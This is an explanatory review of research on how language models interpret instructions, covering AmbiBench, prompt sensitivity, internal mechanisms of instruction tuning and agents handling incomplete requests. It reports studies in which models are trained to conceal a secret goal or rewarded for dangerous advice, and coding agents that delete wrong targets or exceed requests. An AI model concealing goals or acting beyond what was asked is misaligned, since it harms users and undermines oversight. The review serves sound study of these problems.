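O'Brien and colleagues also compared the methods in reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice. When the documents covered several kinds of unsafe behaviour, misalignment outside the special mode stayed low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Inoculation prompting did better when the reward also depended on following formatting rules. Adding such rules to the test questions brought back misalignment in the models trained on the documents but hardly affected those trained with inoculation prompting. The rules had been present whenever the model was rewarded for bad advice,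 and they seem to have become a cue for misalignment themselves.

### Asking for honesty

The evidence is mixed on whether an instruction in training weakens the trait it asks for. If it always did, developers should avoid asking for good behaviour in training prompts. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to give some wrong answers to factual questions and then admit them when asked. The honesty extended to four quite different tasks, in which the model became willing to reveal a secret goal that its prompt had told it to pursue and conceal.

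Adding a training instruction to admit factual errors weakened this effect, as the explanation based on surprise predicts. In two of the four tasks, the model no longer revealed any details of its goal. But an instruction that gave the model a generally honest character strengthened the effect in two tasks. With an instruction to be dishonest, the model revealed more in only one task, although the explanation predicts that this instruction would have the largest effect because it makes the honest answers more surprising.

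Perhaps the narrow instruction made each admission look like obedience to a specific order, while the broad one made it look like part of an honest character, which also applies to secret goals. If so, an instruction affects both how much a model has to learn from an answer and what it learns. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they conclude that anyone who uses prompts to control what a model learns will probably have to tune them for each case.

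## Tests that vary how much the instruction says

Training experiments compare models trained on different data. Another kind of test takes one trained model and varies only the amount of information in its instruction. If adding information raises the score, the model must have used it.

### One item from AmbiBench

Every sentence in AmbiBench, Tamkin and colleagues' test of task ambiguity, has two features that could each determine its label. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. One prompt gives that sentence the label X and a second sentence the label Y, and the model must then label a third.

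| Sentence | Features | Label if the animal matters | Label if the place matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon. | Animal, outdoors | X | X |
| The director is in the museum. | Human, indoors | Y | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow. | Human, outdoors | Y | X |

The two demonstrations fit both rules, but the rules give different answers for the hiker. An informative instruction resolves this by telling the model to output X if the sentence refers to an outdoor location and Y otherwise. The uninformative version replaces the feature with "[category withheld]". Both versions state the allowed answers, so they give the model the same information about format. The demonstrations leave one bit of uncertainty, which naming the feature removes. A model that ignores the instruction should score about 50% with either version, while one that understands it should score about 50% with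 the uninformative version and 100% with the informative one.

The benchmark has six tasks in three pairs. The other two pairs combine religious leaders with pronoun gender, and proper nouns with negation. Each model answered 720 prompts with each version of the instruction. The researchers randomised the feature, the order of the demonstrations and the meaning of the letters. They also gave the prompts to 84 paid participants, each of whom saw one prompt.

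When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time. Some base models did worse because they often answered with a letter other than X or Y. When the instruction named the feature, people were always right on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. OpenAI had trained them on the InstructGPT data and on highly rated model answers. All the other models did poorly, including base models with 175 and 178 billion parameters, smaller OpenAI models trained on human feedback, and T0++.

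Tamkin and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor human feedback is enough without the other. The comparison is not clean because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its feedback-trained models, which may also have been pretrained differently.

These results are evidence against part of the claim that models ignore instructions. Webson and Pavlick had tested models on inference examples, where the task is fairly clear regardless of the template. On AmbiBench, only the instruction determines the correct answer, and the two best models clearly used it. The claim still looks reasonable for weaker models such as T0++, which Webson and Pavlick also tested. But the prompt format may explain part of T0++'s poor performance, since in a related test it often answered with a noun instead of a letter when the prompts used arrows.

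### Learning to settle an ambiguity

In that related test, the instruction never named the feature, and models had to work it out from up to 20 demonstrations. After the first demonstration, each new one has an even chance of separating the two features, so an ideal learner needs three on average. Every model fell well short of this. Text-davinci-002 did best, ahead of the 96 human participants, who did about as well as a base model with 6.7 billion parameters.

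Surprisingly, training on instructions helps a model learn from demonstrations. Tamkin and colleagues point out that some InstructGPT prompts combined an instruction with a few examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, the model would have practiced using the examples to work out what the user meant.

To test this idea, they fine-tuned davinci, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks. Each prompt contained 4 to 20 demonstrations. On the two tasks left out of training, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002, and it appeared to do better over the first eight demonstrations. The researchers repeated this with each pair of tasks held out in turn. Davinci did not improve when they fine-tuned it on control prompts in which only one feature varied, such as sentences about people indoors and outdoors but never about animals.

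The control prompts used the same kinds of sentence and the same labels, so familiarity with the format can't explain the gain. But they didn't require the model to choose between two readings. In the ambiguous prompts, a model could predict the labels reliably only by checking which feature determined them. This suggests that models learn to infer intent from training examples in which several intentions are plausible and something in the prompt shows which is right. The result also fits the theory's account of what training rewards.

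However, the result is narrow because the held-out tasks had new features but the same two-feature design, and the model practised reading demonstrations rather than instructions. OpenAI never released its training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether its models learned this way.

Models that could do a task couldn't always name it. After 20 demonstrations, the researchers asked the two best models what the withheld category was. The models sometimes got it right for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other features.

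### Adding the missing detail to a writing request

A request for a longer text can be unclear in many more ways than an AmbiBench prompt. In *AmbigNLG*, Niwa and Iso (2024) began with 100 writing tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, one of which reads only "Your task is to summarize them." They found 484 unclear points and sorted them into six kinds. The table shows how each kind might be clarified in the request "Write a summary about climate change" and how common it was among their 2,000 test examples.

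| What is unclear | Example of a clarification | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Include "global warming" | 38.6% |
| Context | The main causes are natural phenomena and human activities | 34.6% |
| Theme | Mainly discuss the impact of human activities | 27.7% |
| Length | Answer with 10 to 20 words | 18.5% |
| Structure | Start with a brief definition, then give the causes | 5.9% |
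| Style | Write in a persuasive style | 1.6% |

Adding the relevant clarifications raised ROUGE-L scores by 15.0 points for GPT-3.5 and 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Generic additions, such as a reminder to include the main points, raised them by only 1.5 and 0.4 points, so the benefit didn't come from longer prompts alone.

The gains would probably be smaller in practice. The model that wrote most of the clarifications could see the reference answer, and Niwa and Iso kept a clarification only if it brought GPT-4's answers significantly closer to that reference. An answer will overlap more with the reference if the clarification specifies words that the reference contains.

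A small case study came closer to ordinary use. GPT-3.5 suggested clarifications for 100 requests, and human annotators picked the ones most likely to lead to the reference answer, as a user who knew what they wanted might. The chosen clarifications raised ROUGE-L from 16.5 to 21.7.

The models were poor at identifying which details were missing. When asked about each kind of ambiguity without any examples, they nearly always labelled it as present. Llama 2 correctly classified 98% of the ambiguous cases but only 2% of the unambiguous ones.

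Clarifications also made repeated answers to the same request more alike, which Niwa and Iso take as a sign that the requests had become less ambiguous. But consistent answers are weak evidence that a request was clear, because a model may make the same guess every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming problems whose descriptions lacked information. On 50% to 73% of these problems, depending on the model and test set, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved the same way.

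### Why scores vary between prompts

Many studies report that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's score. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this sensitivity to these studies' prompts leaving out the task. A typical minimal prompt for classifying film reviews gives the review, followed by "My feedback to the film is". A full instruction tells the model to determine the sentiment and lists the options, negative and positive.

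The researchers wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for seven datasets. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In one evaluation, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the allowed labels as the next token. In another, they let the model write freely and searched its text for a label.

On multiple-choice questions, scores varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts but only 2 to 3 points across the full instructions. Average accuracy rose by just 3 points with the full instructions, perhaps because the answer options in the question already made the task mostly clear. When the models wrote freely, minimal prompts often did no better than chance because the models tended to continue the text instead of giving a label.

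The instability may come from very low label probabilities. With minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the labels probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the evaluation was picking the most probable label from words that the model would almost never write. Full instructions usually raised these probabilities. Across prompts, the correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 for this model, and 0.53 and 0.34 for two other Llama models.

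A low label probability can reflect the model's choice of words rather than uncertainty about the answer. After "the film was", a model that confidently classifies a review as favourable would probably write "great" rather than "positive". Merely listing the labels in the prompt also makes them more likely. The study therefore shows the combined effect of explaining the task and naming its answers, as do many of the experiments on shortened instructions.

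Full instructions did not always help. On a dataset of news articles, every model did better with minimal prompts than with full instructions, as did two of the Llama models on other text classification. Pecher and colleagues suspect that the news dataset is peculiar or that small or old models struggle with longer instructions. A prompt such as "This piece of news is regarding" may also already suggest answers like "sports" or "business", leaving less ambiguity for the instruction to remove.

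Adding two demonstrations per class was the most reliable remedy, especially for instruction-tuned models. It improved accuracy and reduced variation with both kinds of prompt. Demonstrations show both the task and the answer format, so this result is consistent with the view that the models had been uncertain about one or both.

### The same input with different instructions

Like Choi's paraphrases, all ten full instructions for a dataset call for the same judgement. A stricter test keeps the input fixed and changes the instruction so that a different answer is right.

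*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* uses questions that a Qwen3.5 model answered correctly under a normal instruction, and measures how often the model gives the same answer when told to do something else. The table shows this failure rate in percent for three of the nine datasets.

| Parameters | Wrong option (science questions) | Opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the result (arithmetic) |
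|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 80 | 94 | 61 |
| 2 billion | 92 | 84 | 22 |
| 4 billion | 36 | 37 | 20 |
| 9 billion | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 27 billion | 1 | 9 | 18 |

The two smallest models could answer only about 16 and 11 of the 180 arithmetic problems to begin with, so their figures in the last column are rough. Wording also mattered a lot at intermediate sizes. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings of the same request.

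An AmbiBench prompt has two equally plausible readings, whereas in these tasks one reading is far more common and the instruction has to override it. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and for the first two tasks the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the first token. Some failures may therefore come from the difficulty of finding an answer and changing it in a single step.

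Document retrieval is a more practical test, because one collection must often serve several purposes. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) studied embedding models used for search, where an instruction such as "find the answer" is added before the query but not the documents. In standard tests, every document is a possible answer, so a model can do well by finding whatever resembles the question. On one set of science questions, a string of random letters was among the best "instructions" for one of the strongest models.

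The researchers therefore added a paraphrase of every query to the collection. The paraphrase is the right result when the instruction asks for similar text, but not when it asks for an answer or a translation. On the science questions, the best of the eight models had put the right answer first 21% of the time with its most successful instruction. With the paraphrases added, this fell to 6%, and no other model reached 4%. Two models still found over 95% of translations in their best language, but the other six fell to between 25% and 67%.

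Myntti and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Qwen3 embedding model. For each query, one instruction made the answer or translation the right result, and another made it the paraphrase. In half the training examples, the wrong results included the text that was right under the other instruction. The table shows what percentage of the time the right text came first.

| Task and model | Normal collection | Unrelated queries added | Paraphrases added |
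|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, before | 72.4 | 68.5 | 1.4 |
| Answers, after | 70.6 | 70.2 | 47.0 |
| Translations, before | 84.4 | 76.9 | 10.2 |
| Translations, after | 83.7 | 83.3 | 56.9 |

Fine-tuning without those tempting wrong results brought no improvement on the paraphrase test, which resembles the AmbiBench control. Under the theory, the lack of improvement may be because a question is much closer to both its answer and its paraphrase than to a random text. If all the wrong results are random, a model can pick the right one without using the instruction.

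The fine-tuned model still failed about half the time, and on the science questions, which came from a different dataset, it improved only slightly.

Weller, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *mFollowIR*, tested smaller changes in meaning. One query asks for articles on the health risks of Teflon. The original instruction accepts any use of Teflon, while the edited one requires a connection with chemicals, so some documents that used to be relevant no longer are. If such a document falls from rank R to rank R′, the model scores

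1 − R/R′

A fall from first to third place scores 0.67, no change scores zero, and a rise gives a negative score. Most of the models failed to adjust their rankings correctly. Models trained with instructions did better, even when the documents were in Russian, Chinese or Persian, but they did less well when the instructions were also in those languages.

### What constructed tests cannot show

The researchers in these tests knew what information was missing and what the right answer was, but people who write real requests often don't notice that anything is missing. Tamkin and colleagues give an example in which a prompt asks for commands that create online storage for employees. Both of its demonstrations pair a Japanese name with a storage region in Japan. For a new employee named Margaret Richards, the model could keep the Japanese region or choose one to match the name. Text-davinci-002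 did both, and it changed the region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. The person who wrote the prompt could easily miss this in a long command.

AmbiBench also has only two possible rules, and one short phrase decides between them. A real application may have dozens of requirements. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. Still, in 41% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was 71% for requirements about format, but 23% for those that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather.

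Stating every requirement did not solve the problem either, because models followed the stated requirements less reliably as prompts grew longer, with a drop of up to 19%. AmbiBench cannot measure this drop because its informative instruction is no longer than the uninformative one. Performance on unstated requirements was also almost twice as likely to drop sharply after a model update, so a test on one version can overstate how reliably a model guesses what the prompt leaves out.

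People may also find it hard to put what they want into words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked participants about their taste in articles, their moral views on stealing bread and their rules for valid email addresses. Some wrote a prompt, while others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4. The model then predicted each person's decisions on new cases. Participants' answers to GPT-4's questions were often more informative than the prompts people wrote, and the questions raised considerations that participants had not thought of.

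## Measurements inside the model

Test scores show whether a model used an instruction, but not how. To study how, researchers have compared the numbers that base models and their tuned versions compute while producing an answer. None of the studies below includes a model tuned on the same answers without instructions, so they can't show how much of any change comes from the instructions in the training data.

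### Heads and activations

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. These numbers, called activations, depend on the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Most layers contain many attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1, and brings in information from each in proportion to its share. A feed-forward network in the same layer then processes each token separately.

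### How far the influence of instruction words reaches

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, measured how much each token in a prompt affects each token in the answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of it tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Their starting point was how far the probability of an answer token falls when one prompt token is missing:

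I(n, m) = p(yₘ | Z) − p(yₘ | Z without xₙ)

Here xₙ is the prompt token, yₘ is the answer token, and Z is all the text before yₘ. Deleting tokens one at a time would be slow, so the researchers estimated the difference from the model's gradients. They rescaled the results so that the most influential prompt token for each answer token scored 10, and set scores of 7 or less to zero. They then combined each prompt token's scores, S₁, S₂ and so on, across the whole answer:

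density = Σₘ Sₘ / (Σₘ Sₘ⁴)^(1/4)

This number is higher when a prompt token influences many parts of the answer. A token that scores 10 for a single answer token has a density of 1, while one that scores 10 for four answer tokens has a density of about 2.8. (The researchers also normalised the densities to make different prompts comparable.)

The table shows average densities for the instruction words in three sets of test prompts. The researchers marked the instructions by hand and counted an answer as following the instruction if it addressed what the user wanted, even if it was factually wrong.

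| Test prompts | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all answers | LLaMA, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Instruction words had a wider influence when Vicuna followed the instruction than when it didn't, and a wider influence in Vicuna than in LLaMA. But the groups overlap a lot, with standard deviations around 0.5. The direction of cause is also unclear, because an answer that follows the instruction will naturally contain more words that depend on it. When one prompt asked for the tone of an email, both models began by repeating the email, but only Vicuna went on to identify the tone. The narrower influence in LLaMA may partly reflect what it wrote, so scoring both models on the same answer would have been a fairer comparison.

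Wu and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights. They described each attention head by the pairs of related words it responds to most strongly, then checked whether tuning had added pairs containing instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify". Among the heads that changed in LLaMA's first eight layers, an average of 66% gained pairs for a given instruction verb, compared with 50% for common verbs in general. The last 16 layers showed no such difference. In Mistral, too, the difference was statistically clear only in the first eight layers.

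The feed-forward networks changed less. The researchers used ChatGPT to label the main directions in these networks' weights and recorded which tasks each might serve. After tuning, the share of directions suited to writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5% and the share suited to coding from 28.6% to 29.5%, while the share suited to translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. The researchers conclude that tuning rotates the model's knowledge towards users' tasks, but shifts of one or two percentage points in labels produced by another model are weak evidence for that.

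### Sensitivity to an instruction in deeper layers

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, tested whether adding an instruction changes how a model processes the same sentence. They put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" in front of sentences from science articles. Then they measured how much the attention among each sentence's own words shifted in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

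The instruction shifted attention in all the models, including the base model, LLaMA, especially in the earlier layers. In the deeper layers, the shift became smaller in LLaMA but larger in the tuned models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Five random words in front of the sentence ("Cigarette first steel convenience champion.") did not produce this pattern. The last layers are closest to the choice of the next word, so the instruction may have affected the tuned models' output more than LLaMA's, though the researchers did not test that. On plain sentences, tuning changed attention very little.

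This comparison was between prompts with an instruction and prompts without one. Testing whether the deeper layers represent which task the instruction names would require comparing the translation prompt with the paraphrase prompt.

### A summary at the end of the instruction

Both studies report correlations. Researchers can test for a cause by changing an activation and seeing whether the answer changes. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of tasks that share inputs. For instance, one task is to give the comparative form of an adjective and the other is to give its antonym, so for a given adjective, only the instruction determines which answer is correct.

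The researchers ran OLMo 2 models on a full prompt and saved the activations at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. They then ran the models on the adjective with only a filler token in front of it, and replaced the filler's activations with the saved ones. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Replacing the activations in two layers at once often helped more than the sum of the improvements from replacing each layer's alone. The instruction's last token therefore carries usable information about the task. In this kind of transformer, a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so that information must come from the instruction alone.

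A simple classifier could also tell from these activations which task the instruction described, with over 98% accuracy across 200 paraphrases of each instruction. (The paraphrases may have shared key words, so this is only moderate evidence that the activations capture meaning.)

One of the instructions was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." When the researchers traced how information reached the answer, they found more strong paths from the first full stop than from the second. So the task description seems to have mattered separately from the list of allowed answers, at least in the 1-billion-parameter models used for this analysis.

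Base models formed the same kind of summary. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches the model to use this summary to select which later pathways process the input. This is less certain than that the summary exists, because their tracing method followed only the strongest attention link at each step.

### Different heads for instructions and demonstrations

In the theory, instructions and demonstrations are two kinds of evidence about a single task, so the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" might produce the same internal state as a list of countries with their capitals. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* using function vectors, which are sets of numbers that make a model perform a task when added to its activations.

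To extract such a vector, the researchers recorded the average output of every attention head on prompts where the model did the task correctly. They then ran the model on uninformative prompts, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the 20 heads with the largest effect across tasks and added up those heads' average outputs for the task in question. They did this once with instructions and once with demonstrations, on about 50 simple tasks.

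When the prompt contained no instruction, adding a vector derived from instructions raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the two methods mostly picked out different attention heads. They shared only 7 of the top 20 in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in those with 8 billion. These counts were the same before and after tuning.

This is evidence against the idea that a model infers one task and stores it in the same form however the user conveys it. But the theory doesn't require a shared form, because two separate mechanisms could each contribute evidence to the same prediction. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that there might be a shared representation that their method can't find.

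Adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone in every model except the 8-billion-parameter base Llama. This suggests the two vectors carry different information, which might help explain why prompts with both an instruction and demonstrations often work well. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector.

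Instruction vectors worked better in tuned models than in base models. In OLMo 2, they improved after SFT and again after preference training, but hardly at all after reinforcement learning. When the researchers added instruction vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models, three of the base models did almost as well as their tuned versions, but the Llama 3.2 base models gained nothing or got slightly worse. The three that improved could evidently do the tasks when given the right internal signal, which fits the claim that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities.

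### The same heads, with different strengths

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. One prompt reads "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", and the model can continue with the false answer from the prompt or the true one. In a longer version, several sentences support the false claim. The table shows how often three base models and their tuned versions gave the false answer, in percent.

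| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, tuned | Longer passage, base | Longer passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 | 26 | 98 | 95 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65 | 22 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87 | 37 | 100 | 99 |

The researchers then identified the heads that most influenced this choice. The overlap between the base and tuned versions ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, where 1 would mean identical sets. If the two versions' top ten lists shared nine heads, they would contain 11 different heads in total, and the overlap would be 9/11, or 0.82. The connections between heads overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61, but still far more than expected by chance. Tuning therefore seems to have changed the strength of existing heads rather than replacing them.

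Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer lowered the rate of false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models. The effect was smaller in the tuned models, which already gave fewer false answers. Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect.

The results complicate the claim that tuning makes models pay more attention to their input. If tuning increased the influence of everything in the prompt, the tuned models should have repeated the false claim more often, but they repeated it much less. The claim therefore has to be limited to instructions, or at least to text that shows what the user wants. A bare statement about Messi contains no instruction to accept it. The task may even be ambiguous, since the prompt could be a text to continue consistently or a question to answer correctly, and a tuned model might favour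 the second reading.

Pandere and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Adding an instruction such as "Assume that the next sentence is true" would have made the task clear and shown whether tuned models can set their knowledge aside when told to. The prompts also lacked the chat format that tuned models normally receive. The longer passages added supporting detail to the short claims, but they also repeated the false answer several times and ended with an explicit question. It is therefore hard to say why the tuned models' resistance nearly disappeared.

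Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found another way tuned models rely less on earlier text. They had 15 models classify nouns as living or nonliving, with each noun appearing four times. By the fourth appearance, all seven base models favoured the right category more strongly than at first, however many other words came in between. The benefit of repetition was generally weaker in the eight tuned models and usually faded as the repetitions got farther apart, and two of these models did worse on repeated words. Disabling the attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the benefit, but only in the base models.

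### Raising attention to the instruction

If paying more attention to an instruction helps a model follow it, increasing that attention artificially should change the answers. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, tested this on seven tuned models without any further training. Whenever the instruction received less than 10% of a token's attention in any head, they multiplied the instruction's unscaled attention weight by

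target share / current share

and rescaled everything to add up to 1. If an instruction had 2% of the attention, for example, its weight would be multiplied by five, for a new share of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.98), or about 9.3%.

Llama 3.1 8B met every requirement on 51% of IFEval prompts, up from 42% without the change. All seven models improved, by between 5 and 11 percentage points. (The paper's text reports an average relative gain of 26%, but the scores in its table give about 18%.) Since the models and prompts were the same with and without the change, the additional attention caused the improvement. This doesn't show that instruction tuning works by increasing attention, because all the models were already instruction-tuned. The effect also isn't specific to instructions. Emphasising the relevant facts in a question-answering test raised the same Llama model's accuracy from 54% to 59%.

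*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) applied a fixed boost to attention on the instruction instead of setting a target share. In Llama 3 8B, this raised success at expressing a requested emotion from 69% to 88%. More attention to an instruction can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned, and accuracy on question-answering tasks stayed at 62.5%.

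A model that attends too much to the instruction can also ignore the rest of the prompt. Guardieiro and colleagues asked a model "How do you define art?" and instructed it to sound sad. When they set the target-share method to 40%, the model described its deep sadness and never mentioned art.

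## Incomplete requests in coding and research work

A request for a literature review or a software fix can leave out far more than an AmbiBench prompt does. People increasingly give these jobs to agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running searches or editing files. When details are missing, an agent can ask about them, state an assumption, or go ahead without doing either.

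### Missing details in research questions

Deep research agents search the web and scientific papers in many steps, then write a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first examined what people leave out of their requests to these agents. Three junior researchers put their own questions to an agent for two weeks and reworded any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information that the first lacked. Of these first attempts, 45% lacked scope (such as a place, period or population), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference (such as a format or a criterion for comparison).

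The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests. A language model scored each report against criteria written for the complete question. The table shows average scores out of 100 on ResearchQA, one of these tests.

| Agent | Complete question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu (8 billion) | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
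| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion) | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |

Vague terms and missing scope lowered scores the most. The columns cover different subsets of the questions, and the third column's figures are rough because only 27 questions had a preference to remove. But the order was the same on DeepResearch Bench, which had 58 such questions. Scores on that benchmark fell by less than 2 points without preferences, 3 to 5 without scope, and 7 to 10 with vague terms.

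How much a missing detail lowered the score depended on whether the rest of the question still led the model to the same content. One question was about using the inhaled drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 83 to 42. Another question was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" changed nothing, because the report discussed severe cases anyway.

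Even omitting all three kinds of detail did not detectably change the share of citations that supported their claims. A user may therefore get a well-sourced answer to a different question from the one they meant and have no obvious reason to distrust it.

The question never mentioned tonsil surgery, so no agent could have worked out that the bleeding followed it. The lower scores therefore reflect the importance of the missing detail more than the agents' ability to infer intent. What an agent does when information is missing is a better measure of that ability.

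### Asking, assuming or going ahead

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user a question, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. These are the percentages on ResearchQA when all three kinds of detail were missing.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
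| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

The agents noticed missing information more often on DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of its responses but still asked for clarification in only 1%. When only the scope was missing, no agent asked for clarification more than 2% of the time on any test.

Agents are sometimes right not to ask for clarification. "How does methotrexate work in eczema?" is a complete question, and many people would be annoyed if an agent replied by asking about severity. Developers also train and test these agents on complete questions, which does little to teach them to ask.

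Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports without one in three of the four conditions. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because an agent probably notices a gap most often when it is hard to fill. A stated assumption at least lets the reader spot the misunderstanding.

The agents presumably based their guesses on what they had learned in training. When questions were incomplete, fewer of their search terms came from the user's question, and more had not appeared in the question, the earlier searches or the documents found so far. The agents also switched between aspects of the topic more often instead of narrowing the search.

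### Acting on the wrong target

A wrong guess in a report wastes the reader's time, but it can do more harm in coding because the agent can delete something. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* using UnderspecBench, a set of 69 kinds of routine operation, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each kind is based on a documented incident, security flaw or behaviour of a real tool.

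Each request had 32 versions, for 2,208 prompts in all. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they named the target (four levels) and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one (two levels). The vaguest target descriptions, such as "the old one", fitted several objects. The files and tools stayed the same, and a program compared the system before and after each run to identify what the agent had changed.

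They tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, all with permission to act without confirmation. The agents acted on a wrong target in 13% to 32% of runs and exceeded the request in 25% to 44%. At least one of these happened in 27% to 46%. Among the runs in which an agent did act, the range was 56% to 68%. (The paper's abstract gives this higher range for all runs, but it applies only to those in which the agent acted.)

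The next table shows averages over the five combinations, only for runs in which the agent acted. A run can count both as acting on a wrong target and as exceeding the request.

| Version of the request | Right action only | Wrong target | Exceeded the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action stated fully | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
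| Action vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Little possible damage | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Great possible damage | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

A vague target did far more harm than a vague action. If the request names a specific file, the file's name and surroundings often suggest what the user wants done with it. But "Delete the old one" doesn't identify which file to delete when there are four old ones.

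The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. They also exceeded the request most often on the systems where that is most dangerous, in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure tasks, compared with 14% to 38% for the other groups of tasks.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all of this. Even when the request named the exact target, agents that acted did more than the task required nearly a third of the time, although some of those requests were vague about what to do with it.

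How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the model, and also on the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% or 45% of runs, depending on the software, and DeepSeek-V4 in less than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, perhaps because an agent that can see four old branches knows exactly what to ask.

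Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. The test also accepts only one safe outcome per task, so it may have marked some defensible actions as wrong.

### When every sample agrees

Developers want to detect incomplete requests automatically. One popular method is to ask a model for the same program several times, on the assumption that a description with several readings will lead to programs that behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* tests that assumption on three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. In MBPP, a set of short Python problems, all ten programs written for a task behaved the same way on at least half of the tasks with altered descriptions.

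On 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved the same way and were wrong, compared with about one in ten tasks with the original descriptions. One original description was for a program that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the correct answer in the tests was the largest whole number.

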